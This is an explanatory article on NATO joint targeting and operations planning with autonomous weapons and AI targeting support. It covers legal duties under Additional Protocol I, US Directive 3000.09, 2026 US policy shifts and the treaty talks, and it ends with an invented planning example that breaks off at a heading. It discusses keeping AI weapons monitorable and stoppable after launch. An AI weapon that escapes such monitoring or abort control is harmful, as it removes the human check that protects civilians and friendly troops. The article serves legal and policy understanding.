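# Joint targeting and operations planning with autonomous weapons and AI-supported targeting

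## How political direction reaches a weapon

Joint targeting is the process a military headquarters uses to select and prioritise targets, match a response to each, and approve the attacks, so that every strike serves the aims of the operation. "Joint" means that at least two services take part, such as an army and an air force. Joint targeting is part of operations planning, which turns a political aim into a plan that forces can carry out. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) publishes a common version of both for its member states and offers it to partners as a framework.

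Two kinds of technology now affect this process: software that proposes targets to a human staff, and weapons that select their own targets after someone has switched them on. The changes each one brings depend on who made each decision before it was introduced and which document conveyed that decision, so this section begins with the ordinary chain of command.

NATO sets out its version in two publications. *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, 2026) covers the plan, and *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) covers the targets. NATO doctrine is descriptive, unlike the Alliance's policy papers, which are prescriptive. It standardises terms and leaves room for judgement, and member states may record reservations. The United States entered ten against AJP-3.9. In one, it kept the right to follow its own doctrine during NATO targeting because it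 defines a target more narrowly than the Alliance does.

### One order, from the Council to a squadron

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, a nation or an alliance sets its security objectives and commits resources to them. At the operational level, a commander plans and runs campaigns and major operations across a theatre. At the tactical level, formations and units fight battles and engagements. NATO uses "operations planning" for work at all three levels and tells staffs to avoid "operational planning", because readers confuse it with planning at the operational level.

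Suppose the Alliance is defending a member state and wants to disable the attacker's surface-to-air missile batteries. The order starts in the North Atlantic Council, the political body in which all member states sit. The Council sets the objectives and the end state, which is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over. It also limits commanders through constraints (things they must do) and restraints (things they must not do).

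The Council normally approves target sets, which are broad classes of things that share a function, rather than individual targets such as a particular air defence battery. AJP-3.9 lists two dozen illustrative sets for a state opponent, including "air defence forces", "electric power", "political leadership" and "general public". The general public can be on the list because NATO counts information campaigns and cyber operations, as well as bombs, as ways of engaging a target. NATO uses "target" to mean anything or anyone a force might act on to produce a physical or psychological effect. Neither this label nor the Council's approval of a set makes an attack lawful.

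The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) is subordinate to the Council, and SACEUR's headquarters, SHAPE, writes the strategic operation plan. Annex II of that plan contains the rules for targeting: the approved target sets, the criteria for identifying a target, the method for estimating civilian harm, and the commanders who may approve attacks. SACEUR's staff and the headquarters below it draft the target sets and send them to the Council for a decision. If the operation later needs a class of target that the Council has not approved, the request goes to the Council through the same chain of command.

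The plan then passes to the joint task force commander, who runs the operation in the theatre and writes an operational-level plan. At this level, the class "air defence forces" is narrowed to particular batteries. Intelligence analysts open an electronic folder on each battery and enter it on a candidate list. A board validates each battery as a target and moves it to the joint target list. The commander then approves a joint prioritised target list drawn from the validated targets. This list is the formal order to the component commands to engage the targets on it.

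A component command directs the forces of one service or domain, such as the air forces in the theatre. Each component receives its own extract from the prioritised list, which may include targets that another component nominated. The air component turns its extract into an air tasking order, and a squadron plans the mission. The aircraft still belongs to a member state, whose representative at the headquarters can veto the aircraft's part in the attack. Even when every board has approved the target, NATO holds lower commanders to their own duties under international law and the rules of engagement, the directives that set when, where, how and to what degree they may use force.

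Permission for the attack itself, which NATO calls target engagement authority, comes from different levels of command depending on the target. In AJP-3.9's sample table for urgent targets, a component commander may approve an attack on a high-threat air-defence missile system, the joint task force commander decides whether to attack a loaded ballistic missile launcher, and SACEUR decides on action against a hostile political leader.

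NATO describes three ways for headquarters at different levels to plan an operation. In sequential planning, each headquarters finishes before the next one starts, which is thorough but slow. In parallel planning, they start within a short time of each other, which suits a crisis but makes the plan less reliable and depends on assured communications. In collaborative planning, two or more levels work on the plan together throughout, which makes coordination faster still but risks groupthink and micromanagement. NATO uses the same planning process for a threat it foresees and for a sudden crisis, and only the time available differs.

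Much of the work on targets happens in peacetime. A NATO unit at RAF Molesworth in England studies the military systems of possible opponents and produces target folders on them. Software that finds or describes targets can therefore shape target lists long before the North Atlantic Council approves any operation.

### The six phases, and where the machines enter

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or options and leaves the decision to a person. The same recognition software can be used in both. On a headquarters server, it flags a suspected missile launcher for an analyst. In a munition that circles over an area until it recognises a launcher and then dives on it, the same software makes the munition an autonomous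 weapon, because no person decides whether to use force after the software identifies the target.

NATO divides the joint targeting cycle into six phases, and the results of the last phase feed into the first phase of the next cycle. The table gives each phase's question in plain words, its output and who decides. AJP-3.9 does not assign autonomous weapons or AI-supported targeting to any phase, so their places in the last column are inferred from the work in each phase.

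| Phase | Question | Output | Who decides | Where AI decision support (DS) and autonomous weapons (AW) enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance | What should the force achieve, against which approved target sets, within what limits? | Annex II of the operation plan; later coordination orders | Joint task force commander, within target sets that the Council approved | DS: compares options for the plan. AW: the planner writes limits on its use into Annex II |
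| 2. Target development | Which people, objects or organisations are valid and lawful targets that serve the objectives? | Validated targets on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if special limits apply; protected entities on the no-strike list | Joint task force commander, or a delegate, as chair of the Target Validation Board | DS: finds, describes and ranks candidates. AW: the staff may have to define a kind of target in place of a known object |
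| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which lawful action would produce the effect, and with what side effects? | Target nomination list; draft joint prioritised target list | Nobody approves an attack yet; the staff recommends to the commander | DS: suggests weapons and models likely damage. AW: the staff weighs it against other means |
| 4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | Which targets come first, and who takes them? | Approved joint prioritised target list; a separate list for each component | Joint task force commander; a higher authority for targets beyond that commander's powers | DS: proposes an order of priority. AW: the commander's approval may cover a kind of target, an area and a period |
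| 5. Mission planning and force execution | How, when and with which unit does the force attack, and do the facts still hold? | Component orders, such as the air tasking order | Component commander, the holder of target engagement authority, and those who carry out the attack | DS: tracks targets and suggests which aircraft to redirect. AW: selects the particular object and attacks it |
| 6. Assessment | Did the attack produce the effect, what else did it do, and is another needed? | Assessments of effects and of unwanted harm; advice to attack again or to drop the target | Joint task force commander, on the staff's advice | DS: compares imagery from before and after. AW: any data it sent back serves as evidence |

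Decision support can enter at every phase, but it does not formally replace the person listed in the fourth column at any of them. It changes what that person sees and how many cases they receive in a day. Whether they still exercise judgement under those conditions is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the table.

In the first four phases of the targeting cycle, the staff considers an autonomous weapon as a means and sets limits on its use. In phase 5, the weapon determines which particular object is the target, which otherwise happens mainly in phase 2. This affects positive identification, which NATO defines as reasonable certainty that an entity is a valid military objective. It has two components, the entity's function and its location. For a fixed missile battery, the staff can establish both before the commander's approval. For a launcher that a munition must find by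 itself, the commander approves a description and a search area, and the launcher's location is not established until after release.

In that respect, the commander directs the munition as the Council directs the commander, by approving a class of targets and leaving individual cases to the level below. But a joint task force commander who receives a target set has an intelligence staff, an operations staff and a legal adviser to help apply it, and answers personally for the result, whereas a munition has only the recognition criteria that its makers and operators gave it.

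### Deliberate targeting, dynamic targeting and combat engagement

How fully the staff takes a target through these phases depends on time. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff knows exist and has validated. Some have a fixed time of attack. Others are "on call", meaning the staff has planned the action but still expects to locate the target before carrying it out.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that arise or that the force finds during the current operations period, usually 24 hours. The staff may already have a partial folder on such a target. If the target is wholly unexpected, the staff has to develop, validate and prioritise it within the same period, often by redirecting aircraft from other tasks. NATO gives component commands a seven-step loop: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Final approval comes in the fourth step, after sensors have located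 the object and begun to track it. The tests are the same as in deliberate targeting, but the people who apply them have less time and usually less information.

Combat engagement applies when events move too fast for either method. A unit meets an opponent and attacks to carry out its task, without a target list or board, under the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement that the Council has approved. NATO also excludes close combat from the procedures in AJP-3.9 and states that those procedures do not limit the use of necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. Belgium recorded a reservation about the diagram that accompanies these categories, objecting that the bar for the law of armed conflict stopped too early, since that law still applies when a force defends itself.

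These exclusions cover some autonomous weapons but not others. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon under the definition above, but it fires in self-defence, so its engagements go through none of the six phases. Such a gun is controlled through the rules of engagement and the commander's decision to switch it to automatic. The phases apply in full to a munition that the air component sends to hunt for launchers behind the front, because a staff had time to plan its use. The planner therefore has to ask first which kind of engagement the weapon is for.

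### Three legal principles

Lawyers take part in the cycle from the start, and three principles of the law of armed conflict come up at almost every step. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm proves excessive.

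### What NATO doctrine says about AI

Very little of AJP-3.9 concerns AI. Its running text contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "uncrewed", and the word "autonomy" occurs once, referring to a component command's freedom to conduct operations in its own area. The most relevant passage notes that NATO lacks some of the automated tools for the last stage of target development and relies on member states to measure target coordinates, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. A member state that uses AI for this work may therefore bring it into a NATO operation under national rules, without any change to NATO doctrine.

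AJP-5 is nearly five years newer, and its Annex D, on future planning considerations, does mention AI. Planners for information and strategic communications are to consider how far, and for what, the force should use AI and machine learning to inform decisions. Targeting planners are to consider "integrating digital backbone derived AI-targeting support solutions". The annex does not explain this phrase or specify which phases such software may serve, who checks its output or what a commander needs to know about it. The paragraph on cyberspace is more practical, and requires planners to identify how multinational automated systems are vulnerable to attack, including data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a system depends on. In a footnote, NATO adds that the annex treats the practical use of multi-domain operations as still contingent. Multi-domain operations are NATO's concept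 for coordinating action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (AJP-3, Edition D, 2025) falls between the two in date. Its summary of changes lists multi-domain operations, a new treatment of risk management and an annex on the operating environment, but mentions neither AI nor autonomous systems. A summary of changes is weak evidence about a whole book, but this one indicates that NATO did not count either subject among the main revisions. The targeting policy underlying the doctrine has also changed. AJP-3.9 (November 2021) cites it as MC 471/1, while AJP-5 (June 2026) cites MC 471/2. Planners using the 2021 text should check it against the newer policy.

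Despite this near-silence, NATO's existing rules still cover the new systems, because they place duties on commanders and staffs whatever tools they use. A target proposed by software needs the same validation as one found by an analyst. AJP-3.9 also states that the method for collateral damage estimation should "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". That rule extends easily to decision-support software, which also gives a person a calculated result to weigh, but it is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because no commander is weighing anything when the weapon selects its target. The judgement that governs that selection has to be in the plan and the weapon's settings before release.

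## The legal and policy limits a planner starts from

A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to exercise judgement before release, so a planner first needs to know whether the law accepts judgement that early. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, although no treaty deals with them specifically. The most detailed rules on preparing an attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The treaty binds most NATO members but not the United States, which never ratified it, and allies interpret some of its duties differently.

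### Article 57, duty by duty

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If a force sends an autonomous munition to search a stretch of countryside for missile launchers for two hours, for example, those duties fall on the staff officers who define the mission and the commander who approves it, since a machine cannot hold a legal duty.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military and have no special protection. Before launching a munition that searches an area for enemy launchers, they can check that its recognition software reliably identifies launchers, that the launchers in the area belong to the enemy, and that no cranes or fuel tankers of similar shape use the roads there. They cannot verify the particular object it will attack, because nobody yet knows which one it will find. States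 generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the enemy jams every data link, the commander can argue that nobody could have checked more than the target description and the search area. A critic can answer that the commander created part of the difficulty by choosing this weapon, and that another reconnaissance flight would have allowed a closer look.

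Verification before launch is most convincing for objects that are military by nature and least convincing for people. Few civilian objects transmit like the radar of an air defence battery, a signal that Israel's Harpy drone has been able to home in on since the early 1990s. The law protects a wounded or surrendering soldier, but that soldier may match the same target description as one who is still fighting.

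Before launch, the staff can fully meet the duty to choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, because all of these choices are made in planning. They include whether to use an autonomous weapon, which warhead to use, when to attack and where to set the boundaries of the search area. To compare the risk to civilians from an autonomous weapon with the risk from the alternatives, the staff needs to know how often the weapon misidentifies objects in similar terrain and weather.

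Planners and commanders must also refrain from launching an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. For the searching munition, the commander has to judge this for every place where it might strike. One judgement can cover the whole area in empty country, but not near a town, because a launcher beside a school has the same military value as one in a field, while striking it would endanger far more civilians. The staff can exclude the town from the search area, or judge the mission by the worst strike it could produce, since an average over the whole area would hide a disproportionate strike.

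Much of this depends on what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify how long an attack lasts or how many strikes it can contain. If the whole two-hour mission is one attack, people decide on it and can perform their duties beforehand. If each strike is a separate attack, no person decides on any individual strike, and the prior approval has to cover events that the commander could not foresee. Treating the whole mission as one attack becomes harder to defend as the mission gets longer and the area gets larger.

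Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once "it becomes apparent" that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it does not say who must act. Because this duty concerns what people learn after launch, the staff can only prepare for it beforehand. They can assign someone to watch the feed and send an abort command, program conditions under which the munition breaks off, or make the mission so short that little can change. The article opens with a duty of constant care for civilians, which fits badly with a reading in which a weapon without a link never triggers the duty to cancel because nothing "becomes apparent" when nobody is watching. That reading would also let commanders avoid the duty by choosing not to monitor the attack.

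AI decision-support systems raise a narrower problem, because a person still approves each target and can perform every legal duty at the usual time. The open question is whether a person who accepts the software's recommendation has done "everything feasible" to verify the target. The answer depends on what that person could have checked but did not.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

A weapon needs a legal review long before anyone plans an operation with it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish them. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

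The most useful part of a weapons review for a planner is the conditions it covers. For example, reviewers may have examined a munition only for use against armoured vehicles in open terrain, with test data from that terrain. Their conclusion would then not cover its use in a city, even though the weapon passed.

Those assumptions are less durable when a weapon relies on software. An artillery shell behaves the same way ten years after its review, but a munition with a retrained recognition model may behave differently even though its casing is unchanged. For example, it may find more launchers but also mistake a type of fuel truck that the old model ignored for a launcher. Article 36 does not define how much change makes a weapon "new". A sensible test is whether the update alters something the reviewers relied on, such as the types of target, the environment, the error rates or the human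 role. That test works only if someone measures how the updated software behaves before a unit uses it, because a small change in training data can have effects that nobody could predict from reading the code.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve a variant of an already approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ substantially from those they approved before.

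The department is also trying to shorten reviews. In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth generally limited legal reviews to ten days from receipt of the necessary information. According to the release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Approvers must also issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, as Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

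Reusing a safety review is reasonable for a gun whose configuration stays fixed. For a system that receives frequent software updates, whether the review is repeated depends on who decides that a change is "material", a term the release does not define. The rule against repeating reviews applies to safety reviews, not legal ones, but a unit that hears nothing from the safety reviewers about a change has little reason to ask the lawyers about it.

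### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system is essentially the one given earlier. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

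Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the setting. The standard does not require constant control of the weapon. The 2012 text did not ban autonomous weapons, and it neither required a "human in the loop" nor used the phrase, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. A commander who understands the weapon and has limited its task may therefore satisfy the standard through the decision to launch.

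The directive does contain firmer requirements, including that weapons must complete engagements within a period and area that match the intentions of commander and operator, or else break off or request further input. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that people who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A planner can write most of this directly into the plan as limits on time, place and type of target.

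An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding decision.

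Four kinds of system skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and select only materiel such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as jammers.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

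The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the widest, and its limits are unclear. The department's examples of a specific target group include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation twenty minutes after reconnaissance aircraft found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it comes close to selecting its own targets, although nobody has changed the weapon or its classification. A planner could avoid the problem by ending the authority to attack once the formation breaks up.

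Classification also depends on how a force chooses to operate the weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as supervised by an operator who can intervene. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. If an order removed that step, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon under the directive.

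Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to make the procedure usable, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but called the result inadequate to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both assessments can be right, because the directive controls how officials approve a weapon and leaves open what they may approve.

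### What Washington changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department until 3 September, 90 days, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. No revised version appears to be public as of late November, so planners outside the department still have to work from the January 2023 text.

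In the memorandum, Trump told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but he also required the AI they adopt to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. If the department applied that definition literally to weapons, a munition that flies without a data link would have difficulty meeting it, and the revised directive would be stricter than the current one. Trump required the revised directive to be consistent with this policy, but he did not specify how controllability applies to a weapon after launch, so the department has some room to interpret the requirement more loosely.

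Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In his letter on the directive, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by systems that recommend targets. He also warned that an incident could lead a host country to restrict US access, basing or overflight. This matters to planners because operation plans usually assume that all three will continue. Congress may also legislate. LawAI notes that drafts of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy and on buying AI.

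The department's AI strategy came earlier, in a January memorandum that promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". It left Directive 3000.09 in force but led officials to give more weight to the risks of delay. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning that the department should accept AI that does not fully behave as intended if the alternative is to fall behind.

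In October the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each responsible for one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in operational use, and four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate, and some were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters to a planner because monitoring is how a staff would learn that the software no longer performs as it did in testing. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

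The Joint Staff also revised the US manual on joint targeting in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The drafters acknowledged serious moral and legal dilemmas and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the manual does not supply. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be accurate, because the official was describing present practice. A NATO staff working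 with US forces should still ask which US rules apply to the operation.

### The United Kingdom and NATO's principles

British policy uses a similarly flexible standard. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy says this involvement could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set on the system beforehand. The ministry turned the policy into internal rules in 2024, in Joint Service Publication 936.

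Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported on 1 June 2026, citing the *Financial Times*, that UK defence officials were considering ending requirements that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The UK's published 2022 policy is looser than the rule in that report, since it allows a person to set limits beforehand without choosing each target. The officials may therefore want to relax a practice, or a rule in unpublished orders, which would not require rewriting the policy. A British planner will see any such change sooner in the national rules of engagement than in a policy paper.

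In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) objects to Britain's plans for more autonomy in targeting partly because the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without that record, the ministry could not show whether a change in human control had made attacks safer or more dangerous.

NATO's AI strategy, which its members adopted in October 2021, lists six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Members committed to applying these principles to the AI they develop or consider deploying. The principles create no new legal duties and give no thresholds, such as an acceptable error rate.

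A planner can still turn two of them into demands. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system, which is close to what a commander needs in order to suspend an attack under Article 57. Reliability calls for well-defined uses and testing within them, so a staff can ask a contributing nation which uses it tested. The nation may refuse for security reasons, and the joint task force commander then has to decide whether to use the system without that information.

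### The argument over a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict all others. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use the weapons. They would also require human supervision and the ability to intervene. A careful staff would adopt largely the same measures to meet Article 57. The ban on targeting people would go further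 than existing law, which allows attacks on combatants with any lawful weapon.

About 100 states want binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations before this year's review conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and Washington has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also records the argument that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. That argument is reasonable against a ban that rivals would ignore, but weaker against limits on area, duration and supervision, because these also protect the user's own troops from a weapon that attacks the wrong thing.

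In September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished early on the 21st. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international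 'killer robots' pact* explains. Some formal sessions had earlier been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. That majority cannot override a veto under the convention, so some observers now want states to consider a separate process. States that favour a treaty could write one without the objectors, but it would not bind the countries that make many of the weapons.

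A new treaty is therefore unlikely to bind a planner before late 2028. But a force that buys munitions with a service life of twenty years may still hold them if a later protocol takes effect, and such a protocol is most likely to affect weapons designed to attack people.

### Limits that suppliers set

Companies can restrict military use of their software through contract terms and by training models to refuse certain requests. Either restriction can prevent a headquarters from doing something the law permits. The issue became public in 2026 through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

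In January the department adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

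The government later set out its position in general terms in NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

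That reading is plausible, but the wording is narrower in one respect. A remote switch, an update or a trained refusal can stop software from running, but a contract clause cannot. The government's concern is strongest where a company has that technical control, because a commander cannot rely on a tool that the company might withdraw during an operation. The company refused because "any lawful use" lets the customer judge what is lawful and safe, and the law does not forbid a force from using a model for a task at which it is unreliable. Article 57 addresses that risk only if the attack's planners know how unreliable the model is, and the developer often has the best information about that.

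A staff cannot settle this dispute, but before the plan depends on a system, it can find out which uses the contract allows, whether the model refuses any task in the plan, and who may change the software once operations begin. The memorandum's rule on modifications helps because an update that needs the government's approval gives the reviewers a chance to check whether their earlier review still applies to the weapon.

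## Writing limits on autonomous systems into the operation plan

In the operation plan, a staff turns general legal and policy duties into limits on a particular weapon in a particular place. AJP-5 divides planning into seven activities: initiation, mission analysis, developing courses of action (possible ways to carry out the mission), analysing them, validating and comparing them, the commander's decision, and writing the plan. Without NATO guidance on autonomous weapons, a planner has to infer what to decide about them in each activity from that activity's purpose.

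In this invented example, an attacker has occupied the eastern districts of a NATO member state, and allied aircraft must cross one of those districts at 06:00. Mobile radars that guide surface-to-air missiles operate there, but the staff cannot predict where they will be. The air component has twelve loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive on what they recognise. The staff proposes to let them search a 10 km by 10 km area for such radars from 04:00 to 06:00. Each munition carries a receiver for radar signals, a camera and a data link to an operator, and can attack once. The area is mostly farmland, with a small town in one corner and a civil airfield near the opposite edge.

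### Initiation

Planning begins when a higher headquarters sends a directive or a warning order. The joint operations planning group, the team that writes the plan, studies it and helps the commander issue initial planning guidance. This guidance covers the legal framework, the main timings and any limits that the commander already knows or expects.

At this point the planner has to find out whether the munitions are available. Their owner may attach conditions to their use, and the legal review may not cover this type of terrain. The planner also needs to know how long the unit takes to load target data and maps and to check the settings. When command levels plan one after another, NATO advises each headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time. With 36 hours left, the joint task force takes up to 12 and the air component up to 8 of the remaining 24, which leaves 16 hours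 for the unit. If preparing the munitions takes 20 hours, the unit has to start before the plan is complete, and the staff must settle the target types before the unit starts.

NATO can also send a small liaison and reconnaissance team into the theatre early to fill information gaps and coordinate with local authorities. In the example, the team asks the defending army which radars it uses and learns that the army owns one of the two models on the target list.

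### Finding constraints, restraints and risks

In mission analysis, the planning group works out what the force has to achieve and what limits its freedom of action. NATO lists several sources of these limits, including international law, the mandate, political and military authorities, and conditions set by nations that contribute troops. Other limits come from time, space and the available forces. The search is limited to two hours partly because the munitions cannot stay airborne much longer.

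AJP-5 uses "constraint" and "restraint" without defining them. It also mixes them, pairing rules of engagement with "constraints" in one passage and with "restraints" in another passage that has the same purpose. A planner can avoid confusion by writing each limit as a sentence with "must" or "must not". In the example, the main constraint is that the air component must make the district safe enough for aircraft to cross at 06:00. One restraint is that the force must not attack the attacker's long-range early-warning radars. The attacker relies on these radars to detect ballistic missiles, and losing them could make it fear a nuclear strike.

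To find limits that nobody has imposed from above, the group can use NATO's factor analysis, which moves from a fact to a deduction and then to a conclusion. NATO's own illustration is a port with little capacity. The deduction is that heavy forces cannot deploy quickly through it, and the conclusion is that the force should send units ahead to enlarge it and prepare alternatives. The same method works for the radars:

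- **Fact:** the defending army uses one of the two listed radar models.
- **Deduction:** neither the signal nor the camera image shows which side owns a radar of that model.
- **Conclusion:** the defending army withdraws its radars from the area before the search, or the staff removes that model from the list.

The staff chooses the first option, which assumes that no friendly radar will be in the area at 04:00. NATO accepts an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and does not allow planners to assume away a critical problem or credit their own forces with unrealistic capabilities. The assumption that the software will recognise the radars reliably fails this test if nobody has tried the software in similar terrain. The staff also needs a branch, an alternative prepared in advance in case an assumption turns out to be false. Here the branch could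 be a later launch, or a search for only the radar model that the defenders do not use.

Every assumption is also a possible source of risk. NATO defines risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives, including favourable effects. During mission analysis, the group describes each risk by its source, cause and consequence. It assesses likelihood and impact later, once it has courses of action to judge. For the friendly radar, the source is the shared model, the cause is a unit that misses the order to withdraw, and the consequence is an attack on allied soldiers. A favourable risk is that the enemy crews notice the munitions and switch off their radars. The aircraft could then cross even if the munitions destroyed nothing, so the plan has to define success as a safe crossing and treat the number of destroyed radars as secondary.

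### Turning conditions to be avoided into rules of engagement

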